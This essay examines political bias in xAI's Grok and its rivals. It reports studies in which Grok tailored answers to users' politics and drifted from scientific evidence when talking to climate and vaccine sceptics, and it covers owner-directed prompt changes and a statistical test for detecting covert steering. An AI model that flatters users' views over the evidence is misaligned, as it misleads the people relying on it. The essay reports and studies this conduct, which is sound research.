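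On climate change, a score of 10 stood for the scientific consensus that warming is human-caused and serious. Grok averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Scores for Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral barely changed. Grok also scored lower with users who strongly accepted the science, at 8.35, than with users who had revealed nothing, so agreement with the user cannot fully explain the differences. Grok's answers also varied with the user and strayed from the evidence in a smaller test on vaccine safety, where its average fell from 6.98 with no information about the user to 3.71 with moderate sceptics.

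The abortion conversations ended with a question about gun control, which the user had not mentioned. Of the answers Grok gave to strong opponents of abortion, 35 percent were a bare "Yes" to free access to guns. Supporters of legal abortion never got that reply. Grok was the only system whose answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion, but this finding is fragile. One AI judge gave "Yes" and "No" the same middling score, and the pattern is not statistically significant when only that judge's scores are used.

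A year after the "MechaHitler" replies, Grok condemned the Nazis every time, even to a user who thought history judged them too harshly.

Vetto found a similar imbalance between users. Grok 4.3 passed 80 percent of the neutrality checks with users on the economic left and 66 percent with those on the economic right. Each group had only 18 scenarios, and some topics may have been harder than others.

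### What changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had already run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and kept the transcripts. This makes it possible to compare the two versions, with 150 answers for each type of user:

| User | Grok 3: share answered | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share answered | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
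| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Timoneda interprets the results as showing that Grok stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodates conservatives. The clearest evidence is in Grok's answers to strong liberals, which went from almost fully in favour of legal abortion to slightly against. Moderate liberals got the same average from both versions, and moderate conservatives got less conservative answers from the newer one. The newer version also took a position in 74 of its 300 answers to conservatives, up from 22.

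A conventional bias score would have shown almost none of this change. Many audits count a refusal as a 5, the middle of the scale, and by that method Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

For example, suppose 50 liberals and 50 conservatives question the old and new versions of a chatbot, and each version answers only ten people from each group. The old version gives the liberals a 9 and the conservatives a 1. The new version gives the liberals a 5 and still gives the conservatives a 1. The average of the actual answers falls from 5 to 3. But if each of the 80 refusals counts as a 5, the new version's total is 400 + 50 + 10 = 460, so its average over all 100 users is 4.6, only 0.4 below the old version's 5.0. The old version's average also makes it look centrist, although every position it took was extreme.

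The same thing happens in Timoneda's real data, where the counts without refusals give an average of 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3.

Few answers remain once the refusals are left out, and the Grok 3 figure for strong conservatives rests on only two. For Grok 4.3, the measured position moved 0.73 points toward the user for each step along the five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Timoneda calculated that if all the refused answers had fallen at whichever end of the answer scale changed this result most, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.27 points away from the user to 2.56 points toward. Almost no system that refuses this often could pass this worst-case test. A milder correction, which assumes that changing a user's politics can only add answers or only remove them, still leaves a gap of at least 3.3 points between strong liberals and strong conservatives.

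Timoneda had not registered the February test in advance, and only one judge, GPT-5.5, scored both versions, which weakens the comparison between them. The comparison also doesn't show that xAI intended the change, which fits Musk's stated aims but which outsiders couldn't distinguish from a side effect of other training decisions.

### Objections to bias tests

One objection to all such research is that a test's wording can create the lean it finds. Models that lean left on questionnaires voted like moderates in Swiss referendums. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) suggests that they may endorse progressive principles in the abstract but not always the resulting policies once they see the trade-offs and counterarguments. Two of the 66 models voted no regardless of which side that helped.

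A model's answers may also depend on who it infers is testing it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, none of them Grok, on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers moved toward the Democrats' by only about an eighth as much.

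The researchers then asked the models about the unidentified user. The models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75 percent of the time they answered that this person wanted the Democratic response. Part of the left lean in such tests may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a presumed liberal academic.

This most weakens tests that ask a model a list of questions without telling it anything about the user, such as Rozado's 2023 questionnaire and the Washington Post's test. A guess about the tester could easily explain a tilt as small as Grok's 12 to 10. It explains Convovo's result less well, because Grok and GPT got identical questions and chose opposite parties. The wording of Convovo's prompt may explain why the models chose anyone at all, but not why they differed.

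The objection largely doesn't apply to Timoneda's experiment, which sets out to measure how the user affects the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel's findings do offer an innocent explanation for its results on Grok. All six models they tested also accommodated conservatives far more than liberals, which they attribute to the models already leaning left and having little room to move further. That explanation doesn't fit Grok 4.3, whose answers on abortion to strong liberals averaged about 4 out of 10, leaving it plenty of room to move toward them, as Grok 3 had done.

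## Should an owner set a chatbot's politics?

The complaints of Musk and his allies add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Rival chatbots lean left.
2. The lean comes from the models' sources and raters, not from the facts.
3. Musk's corrections bring Grok's answers closer to the truth, or at least to neutrality.
4. The owner of a chatbot is entitled to make such corrections.

Vice President JD Vance criticized the politics of AI developers in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported the speech as a warning about free speech. "With the possible exception of Elon Musk," Vance said, the creators of virtually every powerful model are "extremely progressive in their politics", and without accountability to the American people they will embed their worldview in every answer. As an example, he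 said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

A few companies' chatbots answer political questions for a large share of the public. If they all lean the same way, users will struggle to notice, because a second chatbot will confirm the first one's answer. A chatbot with a different outlook would expose their shared assumptions, even if it was slanted too. This is a good argument for a conservative chatbot, but a weaker one for Grok, which Musk sells as "maximally truth-seeking" rather than as a conservative counterweight.

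Four days after the speech, Molloy (2026) replied in The New Republic with *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, mocking the exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The criticism of Musk is fair, but it doesn't show that the other models are neutral. Vance also asked of AI systems, "who do they answer to?" Grok answers to Musk, so the question is at least as awkward for xAI as for its rivals.

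### Do the facts lean left?

The claim that Grok's rivals lean left mostly holds. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all the models, so Republican sensitivities can't explain the finding. Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. The size of the lean is less certain because it depends heavily on the test.

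The cause of the slant matters more to Musk's case. WOAI's *Biased Bots* (2026) quotes Larry Ward, the head of a tech firm, blaming the "woke" people who programmed AI in Silicon Valley. Evidence from training data suggests that the slant comes more from the text that models learn from. That still helps Musk's case, unless the text leans left because the facts support left-leaning views.

Grok offers a partial test because its owner does not want it to favour Democrats. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, so hostile users asking only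 about their opponents did not cause this result.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's bot agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 percent of the time, so that is the realistic upper limit for the bots. Versions of Grok queried through the API did not differ from that limit by a statistically significant amount, but the Grok bot that X users see fell clearly short.

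In a popular summary of the study, quoted by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams wrote that Grok's verdicts "roughly correspond" to those of professionals when it can search. That describes the API versions better than the public bot.

A critic may still argue that Grok and the fact-checkers share a bias. Some of their agreement may be circular, because a model with search can find the fact-checkers' own articles and repeat them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that standard models were poor fact-checkers but did significantly better with a database of claims people had already checked.

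Fact-checkers also choose what to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) analysed 35,014 statements that Snopes and PolitiFact had rated. Compared with the true statements, the false ones were 88.1 percent more likely to mention Democrats and 26.5 percent less likely to mention Republicans. Perhaps people spread more falsehoods about Democrats, or perhaps the fact-checkers look harder for those falsehoods. Nobody has a list of all the false statements in circulation, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

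The shared-bias objection has a limit, though, because Renault and colleagues point out that earlier studies found the same partisan difference using the judgments of crowds rather than professionals. A bias found only in professional fact-checkers would not produce that result. Some of what Musk calls a left-wing lean on checkable claims is probably accuracy. The study has little bearing on questions of value, such as how much to tax the rich.

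### Will models converge on expert opinion anyway?

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay, Williams argues that chatbots spread expert opinion and that Musk will struggle to stop Grok from doing so. Musk can post falsehoods to admirers with few consequences, but a company that sells a model to people of all political views, for every kind of task, will lose customers if the model gives unreliable answers. Williams also doubts that anyone can easily build a highly capable system that is reliable on most subjects but gives crackpot answers on a few.

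In *Pro-social media*, Matthews describes Grok telling users that a shooter named Ross had not been justified in using lethal force, which displeased conservatives whom Musk had drawn to the thread. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which Matthews attributes to the models' training on very similar data.

But that explanation makes the convergence weaker evidence of truth, because four models that learned from much the same text are not independent sources. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* adds that post-training narrows many plausible replies to one safe reply, a process that would reproduce a mistaken consensus as readily as a sound one. According to Hvylya, Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots may narrow the range of views in society.

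His point about customers also depends on their noticing bad answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models changed beliefs in both directions, and people who talked to the misleading version rated it more informative and came away trusting AI more. Users who react like this won't punish a company for misleading them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, so a company that wants to reduce the problem has a simple way to do it.

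### Did the corrections bring Grok closer to the truth?

The case for Musk is weakest here. In the New York Times test, Grok was more neutral without xAI's editorial instructions than with them, and the July 2025 prompt produced an answer on political violence that contradicted several studies. Grok 4.3 also strays from the scientific consensus when it answers climate sceptics, although no one outside xAI knows whether a correction caused this.

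Musk's complaint about Grok's use of a partisan watchdog was fair, but a rule to identify partisan sources on both sides, including those Musk likes, would have addressed it.

### May the owner decide?

Suppose that Musk's corrections did improve Grok. There would still be a question about whether one man should make them.

Musk's defenders can fairly reply that somebody has to set a chatbot's politics, since no developer can train one without making political choices. An employee's judgment isn't more legitimate than an owner's merely because the employee is less famous. The objection to Musk has to be more specific, and most obviously it is that his political interests are strong enough that a judge with as much at stake would have to step aside. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in the administration. He also complains about Grok's answers on subjects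 where he has taken a public side.

Defenders also compare Musk to a newspaper proprietor. Readers have long tolerated owners who set a paper's editorial line, and many of those owners had political ambitions. But everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same pages, so a critic can see what other readers see. Grok writes a new answer for each user, often in private, and Timoneda's experiment suggests that the answer depends partly on the user's politics. Most newspapers also separate opinion from news, while a chatbot presents both in the same way.

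Dissatisfied users can switch to another model. UnHerd argues that most people will choose the most useful AI, whatever its politics, just as Republicans keep shopping at Amazon instead of the right-wing alternative Mammoth Nation. That puts some pressure on xAI. The pressure is weaker on X, where people see Grok's replies to other users without having chosen Grok, and in government offices, where the agency picks the software. Grok may also be weakening another check, Community Notes, the programme in which X users write and rate corrections. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that Community Notes activity fell below its expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. If Grok is replacing the programme, a single owner is gaining control over corrections that many users used to write and rate.

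xAI's published prompts are a better answer than most of its rivals can give to the charge of secrecy. They let outsiders see some changes, but usually after users have already received the new answers, and they reveal nothing about training. No outside body has to approve a change, or can reverse one.

An owner may therefore give a chatbot a political outlook, much as a publisher may, if users know about it. The problem is that Musk makes partisan adjustments to Grok while telling the public that it has no slant.

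### What rival developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have written general standards, which are easier to defend than fixing answers one complaint at a time. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, said the models should not steer users toward an agenda of their own. They called for a fair account of the significant views on a disputed question, with attention to how well the evidence supports each, and left the model to determine which questions are really in dispute.

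Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, published a test of even-handedness in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an argument for each party's healthcare policy, and a Claude model judged whether both got equally good help. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, slightly above Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95. Like xAI's "soft bias" measure, the test checks whether a model treats both sides equally, not whether its answers are true. It also doesn't measure which side a model takes when users ask for its own view.

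Both companies can rewrite their standards, and neither document gives outsiders a veto or covers what would happen if an executive wanted a particular political answer changed. The standards offer some protection because written rules make later exceptions easier to spot.

### How much can a slanted chatbot change minds?

A chatbot probably can't change its users' political views much through hints alone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

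| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. Other findings also suggest the danger is smaller. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Grok the least persuasive and Claude the most. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the average shift fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again that September. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where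 is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

However, the covert experiment did not test much of what worries people about Grok. It covered one economic policy for eight weeks, and the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A chatbot with a fixed slant would also reinforce the views of people who agree with it, perhaps for years. The experiment also did not test what happens when users ask for a verdict, as they do when they tag Grok under a post or ask whom to vote for. Renault and colleagues tested chatbot fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found that reading them made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split by party, which did not happen with Perplexity. A reputation for partisanship may therefore reduce Grok's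 influence, even when it is right.

### Federal rules and disclosure

The US government's most direct leverage over xAI is as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. It also calls for both truth and neutrality, as xAI does, but doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict.

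Agencies have applied the order mainly through paperwork. Under guidance the White House budget office issued in December 2025, vendors supply documents such as usage policies and summaries of a model's testing, along with a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance set no common test of neutrality. Public Citizen and other advocacy groups cited the order in August 2025 when they asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, but a month later the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to every agency for 42 cents per agency. The rules cover only what the government buys, so xAI can still change the public version on X as it likes.

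Disclosure could help those users if they see it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label had only a small effect. Few people who tag Grok under a post will have read its prompt on GitHub. An in-app notice that xAI had changed Grok's political instructions would reach more of them.

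### Testing for steering from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes that a company doesn't announce. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose that needs only a model's answers. An auditor asks a few open questions about politics or religion several times each, saves the answers, and repeats the process later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are.

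A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so some difference between the old and new answers is normal. To find out how much, the software mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce groups as dissimilar as the real ones, the chance of seeing so large a difference without any real change is about 1 percent. That is below the test's 5 percent threshold, so the software flags a change.

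Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a copy they had edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected the change in all 37 cases where the prompt had changed and gave no false alarms in the 13 where it had not. With GPT and Claude models and shorter prompts, it was right 95 to 100 percent of the time. They could not test the altered prompt from the Grok 3 episode because xAI never released it.

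An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the answers moved left or right, or became more accurate. Even correcting a typo in the prompt can set it off. The experiments tested only prompt changes, and Grok's live searches would add another difficulty because its answers can change with the news. The auditor would also miss any slant already present in the first saved answers. An auditor would therefore need to save answers before each update, then have people of different politics read the ones that changed and check them against the evidence.
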